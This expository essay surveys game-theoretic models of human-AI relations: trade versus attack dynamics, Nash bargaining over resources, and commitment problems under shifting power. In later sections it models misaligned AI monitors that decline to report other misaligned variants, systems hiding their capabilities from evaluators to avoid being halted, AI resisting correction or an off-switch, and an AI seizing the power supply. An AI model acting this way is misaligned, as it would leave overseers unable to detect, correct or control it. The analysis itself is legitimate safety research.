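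Humans and AI systems are better described as two populations that adapt to each other. Trade then spreads on each side when more than one sixth of the other side trades, and a high share of traders on one side can make up for a low share on the other. If half of the AI systems trade at first and both sides adapt equally fast, trade takes over if at least about 1.7% of humans also trade at the start. If AI systems adapt ten times as fast as humans, that minimum rises to about 9.6%. The faster side gives up on trade sooner when it meets attackers, which leaves the slower side less time to start trading.

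This kind of learning requires many encounters that both parties survive. A permanent takeover happens once and leaves nobody to learn from it. The dynamics can therefore describe how companies and AI systems come to honour contracts or resist individual shutdowns, but not how a takeover happens. The expectations formed in those smaller encounters could still matter in a larger crisis.

### Rare mistakes and the very long run

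A population that reaches an equilibrium in the replicator dynamics never leaves it. Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993), in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, added rare mistakes. Young (1993), in *The Evolution of Conventions*, studied players who respond to a sample of recent play and sometimes make mistakes. A state is stochastically stable if the population spends a substantial share of its time there even as the probability of a mistake approaches zero. In symmetric games with two strategies and two strict equilibria, only the risk-dominant equilibrium is stochastically stable.

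The reason is that leaving a larger basin takes more mistakes at once. Consider 100 players who respond each round to what the others did in the last:

| V | Mistakes needed to leave mutual attack | Mistakes needed to leave trade |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5,250 | 80 | 21 |
| 10,000 | 17 | 84 |

When V is 5,250, everyone would be more than five times better off with trade than with mutual attack, but in the very long run this population spends nearly all its time attacking.

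The switch to the long-run outcome can take too long to matter. Suppose that V is 10,000, everyone attacks and each player makes a mistake 1% of the time. Moving to trade takes seventeen mistakes in the same round, which happens about once in three quadrillion rounds. With only ten players, two mistakes are enough, and the wait is about 230 rounds. In large populations, the starting point may therefore determine the outcome for any period that people care about. The theorem also assumes that the two kinds of mistake are about equally likely. If accidental attacks are far more common than accidental offers to trade, the population can spend most of its time in mutual attack even when trade is risk-dominant.

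### Checking what AI systems produce

Similar dynamics could shape how people use AI systems that aren't hostile. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) studies a game between human users. Each user either checks an AI system's output when the task calls for it or delegates the work and accepts the result. Checking takes effort, while the harm from unnoticed errors falls on everyone, so Hila models the choice as a prisoner's dilemma.

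Hila describes three possible collective outcomes. In "delegation lock-in", careful users stop checking because they can't keep pace with users who don't check. In "stratified assurance", a lasting minority keeps checking. In "high-integrity provenance", institutions require people to disclose their use of AI and document their sources.

Under the replicator dynamics, a prisoner's dilemma leads only to lock-in, because delegating earns more than careful use whatever share of users is careful. A minority of careful users can last only if the payoffs are different. Hila suggests they could be different because some people use AI to understand a subject better, and for them checking is part of the benefit.

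Small groups play a different game, in which each member wants to follow the norm the others follow, and disclosure by all is better than disclosure by none. Suppose a member who discloses gets 4 among others who disclose and 0 among others who don't, while a member who doesn't disclose gets 3 among those who disclose and 2 among those who don't. Disclosure spreads only if more than two thirds of the group disclose at the start. A penalty of 1 for not disclosing lowers that threshold to one third. This illustrates Hila's claim that institutions can select an equilibrium without removing anyone's self-interest.

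Hila also gives a formula for lock-in. If n people delegate, each gets

P(n)/C + rn,

where P(n) is the quality of the results, C the effort that delegating takes, and r the benefit of working in the same way as one more person. Quality eventually falls as errors spread and people lose the ability to notice them. Delegating can still become more attractive, as long as each extra user adds more through r than they take away from P(n)/C. The model has no numbers for the point at which quality starts to fall, and the formula doesn't say what a person would get by checking. It explains how lock-in could happen, but it can't show when it would.

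### A race in the laboratory

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave in a race between two developers. In each round, both participants chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a participant forward 1 step, while Unsafe moved them 1.5 steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. Each Unsafe choice also raised that participant's risk of a setback if they won or tied the race. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the treatment. A race lasted at least five rounds, and each further round had a 20% chance of being the last.

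The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and that their attitudes to risk would predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction. The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The clearest was that people responded to their opponent. For a participant who had just played Safe and was level in the race, the odds of choosing Unsafe were between 1.8 and 1.9 times as high if the opponent had just played Unsafe. People who started with Unsafe tended to choose it more often later.

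The evidence for the title's claim about falling behind is weaker. When both participants had just played Safe, a bigger lead was associated with fewer Unsafe choices, but this result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the researchers excluded first-round choices (p = 0.113). But when a participant had just played Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimates imply that a bigger lead was associated with slightly more Unsafe play. These analyses were exploratory, so a new experiment would have to confirm the results.

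Fernández Domingos and Han also built an evolutionary model with four strategies: always Safe, always Unsafe, and two that respond to the opponent's last move, one starting with Safe and the other with Unsafe. The last two resemble tit-for-tat and suspicious tit-for-tat. When the model made successful strategies spread strongly and mutations rare, the most common strategy depended on the maximum risk:

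| Maximum risk of a setback | Most common strategy in the model |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | Always Unsafe |
| 60% | Start Unsafe, then respond to the opponent |
| 90% | Start Safe, then respond to the opponent |

The model fitted the participants' behaviour best with quite different settings, in which payoffs had only a weak effect on which strategies spread and the mutation rate was 5%. All four strategies therefore stayed in use. The 1993 theorems, by contrast, assume that mistakes are vanishingly rare. In races this short, the participants' first moves predicted their later choices better than the maximum risk did.

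## What growing AI capability does to a peaceful bargain

Even if humans and AI systems settle on peace, they still have to divide resources, and peace guarantees neither side a good share. The models so far have compared peace with war, but peace can still leave humans much worse off than they were before AI, especially if AI systems stop needing people.

### Nash bargaining and the disagreement point

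In 1950 Nash also proposed a rule for how two players would divide the gains from an agreement. It belongs to cooperative game theory, in which players can make binding agreements. Each player has a disagreement point, the payoff it gets if bargaining fails. Nash's solution is the agreement that maximizes the product of the players' gains over their disagreement points.

Suppose humans had resources worth 50 before AI, and AI raises the total to 100. If bargaining fails, the two sides compete for land and energy and waste some of both, leaving humans with 10 and AI systems with 50. An agreement saves the 40 that would be wasted. Nash's bargaining solution maximizes the product of the two sides' gains, which is largest when they split the 40 equally. Humans therefore get 30, less than the 50 they had before AI, and AI systems get 70.

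Neither side fights, and both do better than they would without an agreement. The bargain is also Pareto-optimal, meaning one side can get more only if the other gets less, but humans still have 20 less than they had before AI.

A threat can change this bargain even if nobody carries it out. If AI systems could push the human disagreement point down from 10 to 0, an agreement would save 50 and humans would get only 25. A later version of the rule allows unequal bargaining power, to represent advantages such as patience or speed. If the human disagreement point stays at 10 and AI systems have 75% of the bargaining power, they take 30 of the 40 that an agreement saves, and humans get 20.

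### Mohseni's model

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) builds a model around the difference between the disagreement point and life before AI. Biologists call a relationship between species a mutualism if both do better than they would without each other. Mohseni applies the same test to humans and AI, so their relationship counts as a mutualism only if humans are better off than they were before AI existed.

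Humans get a share x of one unit of resources, and the AI, which the model mostly treats as one player, gets the rest. The outcome depends on these quantities:

- Capability, κ, is how much the AI achieves of its own goal with each unit of resources.
- Independence, θ, is the fraction of its productivity that the AI keeps without human help. At θ = 0 it can do nothing alone, and at θ = 1 it doesn't need people at all. To get their help, it must leave them at least a minimum share m, which keeps up human labour, institutions and infrastructure.
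- Each side has a cost of conflict. Humans lose some fraction of their pre-AI payoff if bargaining fails, and the AI loses γ, measured as a fraction of what it could produce with all the resources.
- Bargaining power, p, is the AI's weight in Nash's solution.
- Alignment, α, is the weight the AI puts on the human payoff. Its own goal gets the remaining weight, 1 − α.

The human payoff is 1 − e^(−sx), where x is the human share of resources and s is how productive those resources are in human hands. Before AI, humans had everything (x = 1) and s was 1, so their payoff was 1 − 1/e, or about 0.632. AI raises s, so humans can reach the same payoff with a smaller share, xₕ = 1/s. If AI makes resources ten times as productive, humans need only a tenth of them to live as well as before.

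### When exchange is enough

Consider an AI with α = 0, which gives humans resources only in return for something. Working alone with all the resources, it produces κθ. If it leaves humans a share x of at least m, they cooperate and it produces κ(1 − x). It gains from this if

κ(1 − x) > κθ, or x < 1 − θ.

Humans gain if x is above xₕ. A share that benefits both therefore exists only if

max(m, xₕ) < 1 − θ.

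With s = 10 and m = 0.05, θ must be below 0.9. Capability, κ, drops out of the condition because it multiplies both the AI's output with humans and its output without them. A far more capable AI would still gain from paying humans enough if it depended on them as much as before.

Humans also have leverage if they can hurt the AI when bargaining fails. The AI will then accept human shares up to 1 − θ + γ, where γ is the size of the harm. If the AI is fully independent, humans can stay above their old standard of living only if γ is more than xₕ, which is 0.1 in the example. Mohseni doesn't count a relationship that rests on this threat alone as a mutualism, since the AI would do better without people.

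Suppose humans can always destroy 20 units of the AI's output. That is 20% of what an AI with a capability of 100 can produce, which is enough to keep the peace, but only 2% of what an AI with a capability of 1,000 can produce. The threat stays effective for longer if the damage grows with the AI's capability. Salib and Goldstein suggest a "dead-hand" system that would cripple the production of advanced AI chips in an emergency. People could mostly get by on ordinary computers, while an AI that ran on advanced chips might lose a large fraction of its output however capable it was.

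Leverage makes a good bargain possible, but humans may not get one. The table is for an AI with θ = 0.5 and assumes that humans would lose half of their pre-AI payoff if bargaining failed.

| AI's bargaining power | Human share | Human payoff (0.63 before AI) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.84 |
| 0.82 | 0.10 | 0.63 |
| 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.53 |
| Approaching 1 | 0.05 | 0.39 |

In the last row, the AI gives people only enough to keep them working. If humans would lose 90% of their pre-AI payoff when bargaining failed, instead of half, the bargain would leave them below their old standard of living once the AI's bargaining power passed about 0.72.

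Mohseni also follows one invented path along which the AI's capability, independence and bargaining power all grow, with s at 3. An exchange that benefits both sides remains possible until θ reaches two thirds. But once θ passes about 0.34, the AI's bargaining power has grown enough that the actual bargain leaves humans worse off than before AI.

### How much alignment replaces leverage

Once θ is 1 and humans can't impose any costs, an AI that doesn't care about them gains nothing by leaving them anything. With alignment α, it gives up (1 − α)κx of its own goal, by its own weighting, when it leaves humans a share x. It gains α times the human payoff. At the share xₕ, humans are exactly as well off as before AI, with a payoff b of 0.632. The AI prefers leaving them this share to leaving them nothing if

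αb > (1 − α)κxₕ, or α > κxₕ/(κxₕ + b).

Larger shares make the condition harder to meet, because each additional unit of resources adds less to the human payoff. The right-hand side is therefore a lower bound on the alignment that mutualism requires under any bargaining rule. If the AI has nearly all the bargaining power, it chooses the share that maximizes its payoff, and the requirement rises to κ/(κ + s/e).

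| Capability, κ | Lower bound on alignment | Required if the AI has nearly all the bargaining power |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 1.00 (0.996) |

These values use s = 10 and depend on the units of the two payoffs. If we multiplied the human payoff by 100 and left the AI's unchanged, the three lower bounds would be 0.02, 0.14 and 0.61. An alignment of 0.94 therefore doesn't mean that an AI is "94% aligned" in any sense a developer could measure. Mohseni claims only that the requirement approaches 1 as capability grows, which is true in any fixed units.

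Even that claim depends on what Mohseni calls the premise of insatiable goals. Under this premise, as the AI becomes more capable, the value it places on an extra unit of resources grows without limit relative to the unit's value to humans at the share xₕ. An AI that hunts for prime numbers may satisfy the premise, since it can always use another data centre, but an AI that wants to finish a particular task and then stop doesn't. The premise also fails if AI makes resources in human hands more productive as fast as its own capability grows. If s always equals κ, the lower bound stays at 0.61.

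A numerical test in the same paper shows how much depends on this. Mohseni solved the model for 16,384 combinations of parameters. When the value of the AI's goal grew with its capability, about 42% of the combinations required an alignment of at least 0.9. When it didn't, none did. (These percentages reflect the ranges that Mohseni chose for the parameters, so they aren't probabilities.)

A persistent threat would also lower the requirement. If humans could always destroy a fraction γ of the AI's output, the same calculation gives

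α > κ(xₕ − γ)/(κxₕ + b).

When γ is 0.05, a share that keeps humans at their old standard of living becomes acceptable to the AI at an alignment of about 0.47 if κ is 100, and about 0.50 if κ is 1,000. The alignment required no longer approaches 1. An AI with enough bargaining power might still hold out for a smaller human share.

The exchange condition and the alignment bound are proved, as is a theorem that the human share never rises when the AI's independence, its bargaining power or the human cost of conflict increases. Mohseni assumes, but does not prove, that independence and bargaining power grow with capability, that conflict becomes more costly for humans, and that the costs humans can impose shrink relative to what the AI produces. The argument for growing independence is that AI may learn to do all human work and robots may take over the supply chain for computing. But independence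 can stay below the limit if people keep finding new tasks that AI can't do without them.

### Selection among AI variants

An AI population that starts out aligned may not stay that way, because developers copy, modify and retire AI systems. Suppose that variants spread in proportion to the resources they keep. Out of one unit of resources, an aligned variant leaves humans 0.1 and keeps 0.9, while a misaligned variant leaves humans nothing. If monitors catch 80% of misaligned variants and take half the resources of each one they catch, the expected sanction is 0.4 and a misaligned variant keeps 0.6 on average. It then spreads more slowly than the aligned variant and dies out.

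If the monitors are themselves AI systems from the same population, misaligned monitors won't report misaligned variants. With a share z of the population misaligned, the expected sanction falls to 0.4(1 − z). The two kinds of variant do equally well when

0.4(1 − z) = 0.1, or z = 0.75.

Misaligned variants die out below this tipping point and take over above it. Each outcome has its own basin of attraction, as in the stag hunt.

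The tipping point of 75% falls quickly as monitoring gets worse. It is 50% if the expected sanction starts at 0.2, and about 17% if it starts at 0.12. If the sanction starts at 0.1 or less, even a single misaligned variant can spread. Mohseni recommends drawing monitors from outside the AI population. The sanction would then stay at 0.4 whatever the share of misaligned variants, and that share would shrink from any starting level.

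The assumption that variants spread by keeping resources is questionable. Developers choose which systems to copy, and customers choose which to use, so the process may be closer to animal breeding than to natural selection. The model can include these choices by counting a product's retirement as a sanction, but then the result depends on whether developers and customers can recognise misalignment and are willing to pay to avoid it.

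### Promises under shifting power

The bargaining model assumes that both sides keep to their agreement, which is hard to ensure if one of them is getting stronger. The political scientists James Fearon and Robert Powell developed this argument for wars between states. A rising power can't credibly promise to keep today's terms once it is strong enough to demand better ones, so the declining power may prefer to fight while it still can. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies the argument to humans and AI.

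Suppose there are two rounds, each with resources worth 1. A war in the first round destroys 20% of the resources in both rounds, and the winner takes the rest. Humans would have a 90% chance of winning a war in the first round, but only a 10% chance in the second.

Attacking now is worth 0.9 × 0.8 × 2 = 1.44 to humans. If they wait, they can get at most everything in the first round, which is worth 1. In the second round, the AI can expect 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 from war and won't accept less, which leaves humans at most 0.28. Peace is worth at most 1.28 to humans, less than the 1.44 from attacking, so they attack.

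Both sides would be better off with a promise that humans would get 0.8 in each round. Humans would get 1.6 in total instead of the 1.44 they expect from war, and the AI would get 0.4 instead of 0.16. But in the second round the AI could get 0.72 by fighting instead of the promised 0.2. Humans can see this in advance, so the promise doesn't stop them from attacking.

In this example, humans have reason to attack only if their chance of winning in the second round falls below 30%. If it fell only to 70%, peace could be worth up to 1.76 to them, and they would have no need to attack. Goldstein expects large and sudden shifts in the human–AI case, because new abilities can appear abruptly as developers scale systems up, and because AI systems may speed up their own improvement. Some possible compromises would also shift the balance. Accepting an off-switch would weaken an AI system in every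 later dispute, and being allowed to improve itself would strengthen it.

Mohseni models humans who halt the development of more capable AI rather than attack. Halting can leave both sides worse off than a promise that the AI could be held to, and moderate alignment doesn't necessarily help. In one example, where independence and bargaining power could take many values after the transition, humans halted wastefully in this way in 65% of cases with an unaligned AI and in 86% when alignment was 0.8. Humans had more to lose by continuing with the more aligned AI because it treated them so well in the first period. Wasteful halts disappeared once alignment passed about 0.995.

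### Disagreement and concealment

Two sides can also fail to reach a peaceful bargain because they disagree about who would win. Salib and Goldstein give an example in which war destroys 20% of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning the rest. War is then worth 40% to each, and both prefer any division that gives them more than that. In general, if A wins with probability w and war destroys a fraction d, A's share can lie anywhere between

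w(1 − d) and 1 − (1 − w)(1 − d).

(*Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* gives the upper end as (1 − w)(1 − d). In this example that would also be 40%, which would leave nothing to bargain over.)

This range can disappear if each side is too optimistic about winning. If war would destroy 20% of the resources, and humans and the AI each put their own chance of winning at 70%, each expects to get 56% of the original resources from war. No division can give both sides that much. With this level of destruction, bargaining fails once the two estimates add up to more than 125%.

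Goldstein thinks such optimism is likely. Humans may assume that AI systems will always be docile and put their own chance of victory near 100%, while AI systems may analyse the same evidence in unfamiliar ways. Each side also has a reason to bluff, and humans can't easily check an AI system's bluff without a reliable measure of its capabilities. Goldstein recommends better tests of AI capabilities and limits on how fast they grow.

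If humans would halt any system they found to be highly capable, tests can give such systems a reason to hide their abilities. Suppose continuing is worth 10 to a highly capable system, and evaluators catch 40% of attempts to hide. Hiding is then worth 6 on average, so the system hides its abilities if the burden of doing so is less than 6. In Mohseni's model, both aligned and misaligned systems do this, because both lose by being halted. The result assumes that highly capable systems are rare enough for humans to continue with one that appears weak. Under these conditions, humans cannot infer from concealment whether a system is aligned.

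If war begins, the two sides may also find it hard to limit. Human enemies have often spared each other's cities or refrained from using gas, partly because each side could retaliate in kind. Goldstein points out that AI systems may have no civilians or cities to spare. He models the choice between limited and total war as a stag hunt. Each side gets 0.4 if both show restraint and 0.1 if both wage total war. If only one side escalates, it gets 0.3 and the other gets 0. Restraint is the better choice for a side only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to show restraint too.

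### Comparative advantage and wages

The most developed argument that humans will keep their leverage relies on comparative advantage, which a person has in a task when they give up less than others by doing it. Salib and Goldstein give the example of Alice, a lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour and could prepare her own tax return in half an hour. Betty, an accountant, would take an hour and charge $300. Alice is still better off hiring Betty, because she can earn $500 in that half hour. Similarly, an AI that was better than people at everything might pay them to maintain its servers so that it could use its computing power for something it valued more.

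The argument goes back to Smith (2024), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*. IC² Institute's *Will AI Really Replace Our Jobs?* quotes him as calling good jobs for most people "possible — perhaps even likely", which is short of certain. When he reposted the article two years later, he complained that many readers had missed this qualification.

Whether a peaceful bargain lasts depends on what the AI is short of. An AI that is short of computer chips can gain by paying people in food and energy, since people don't need its chips. But if it is short of energy, people use up what it lacks. Salib and Goldstein accept that such an AI would have a strong reason to seize the world's power supply and let people starve. Smith also makes an exception for cases where energy can be turned into more computing.

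Mohseni replies that comparative advantage shows only that humans add something, meaning that θ is below 1. Suppose an AI produces 100 without people and 104 with them. It benefits from trade, but it can give humans at most about 4% of the resources, and in the worked example they need 10% to live as well as before. Competition between AI systems for human workers could raise the human share to that 4% but no further. If several human groups can supply the same thing, they undercut one another until each gets only its disagreement payoff.

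Mohseni cites Restrepo (2025) and Korinek and Suh (2024) for the result that once AI can do every task, wages fall to the cost of the computing needed to replace human work. This is compatible with comparative advantage. Betty can charge up to $500 because Alice's time is scarce. If Alice could rent a copy of herself for $20 an hour, Betty couldn't charge more than $10. People might still have work, but their pay would depend on the price of computing. *Why I'm worried about job loss* also notes that people can keep a comparative advantage while wages collapse and most of the returns go to the owners of capital.

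Salib and Goldstein's case is stronger than this reply suggests in one respect, because an AI could compensate people partly with knowledge, such as a vaccine formula, which it still has after sharing it. In Mohseni's model, this knowledge makes the resources humans hold more productive. If s rose to 100, humans would need only 1% of resources, and trade worth 4% could support them if people kept working for so small a share. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether AI reduces human needs for land, food and energy faster than it reduces its own need for people.

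### Would an independent AI leave people alone?

An AI that doesn't need people might have no reason to harm them either. Mohseni attributes this argument to Matthew Barnett, who adds that it takes little to satisfy people who care only about consumption. In the model, the argument amounts to assuming that if bargaining fails, humans keep what they had before AI, even if the AI is indifferent to them.

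Mohseni accepts this. Mutualism would have ended, because humans would gain nothing from the AI, but they wouldn't be worse off than before. They would become worse off only if the AI took something they need, which it could do without violence by outbidding them for land or energy. Most of the horse population in the United States disappeared without violence after tractors and cars replaced horses. An AI with limited goals might never compete with people on that scale, so Barnett's argument is strongest if the premise that AIs have insatiable goals is false.

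People may also want to keep the ability to correct an AI. If they put weight c on control and 1 − c on consumption, and would use full control to correct the AI with probability ρ, an AI with nearly all the bargaining power will accept correction only if its alignment is at least ρg/(ρg + c), where g is the value of the AI's goal at the agreed division and can't exceed 1. With ρ = 0.5, g = 1 and c = 0.25, the AI's alignment must be at least two thirds. This requirement doesn't grow with capability, but it rises to 0.8 if humans always correct the AI, because the AI gives up more when oversight is more effective.

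### Can law replace leverage?

The economist Robin Hanson has argued that humans and AIs need mutually accepted law more than shared values. People could then live on income from what they own, as retired people do, even if nobody wanted their labour.

Mohseni objects that somebody has to enforce the law after humans have lost their leverage. If other AI systems enforce it, the outcome depends on whether they care about humans. If a constraint inside each AI system enforces it, that constraint is a form of alignment. Contract rights have a similar limit, because they discourage an attack only while an AI system would gain more from trading with humans than from attacking them. Salib and Goldstein agree that these rights fail with high-power systems, and propose using the law to delay their arrival. The law could give AI systems rights along with duties not to increase their own capabilities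 without human oversight, or not to improve at certain tasks that people still do better.

AI systems might also enforce property law even if they didn't care about humans. If they needed secure property to trade with one another, an AI system that seized human land could make the others fear for their own. In Mohseni's terms, this would be a cost of conflict, and unlike a fixed human threat, it could grow with the AI economy. With s = 10, it would have to exceed 10% of what an independent AI could produce. AI systems would also have to expect that an exception for human property would lead to others, but European settlers took land from indigenous peoples and still kept property secure among themselves.
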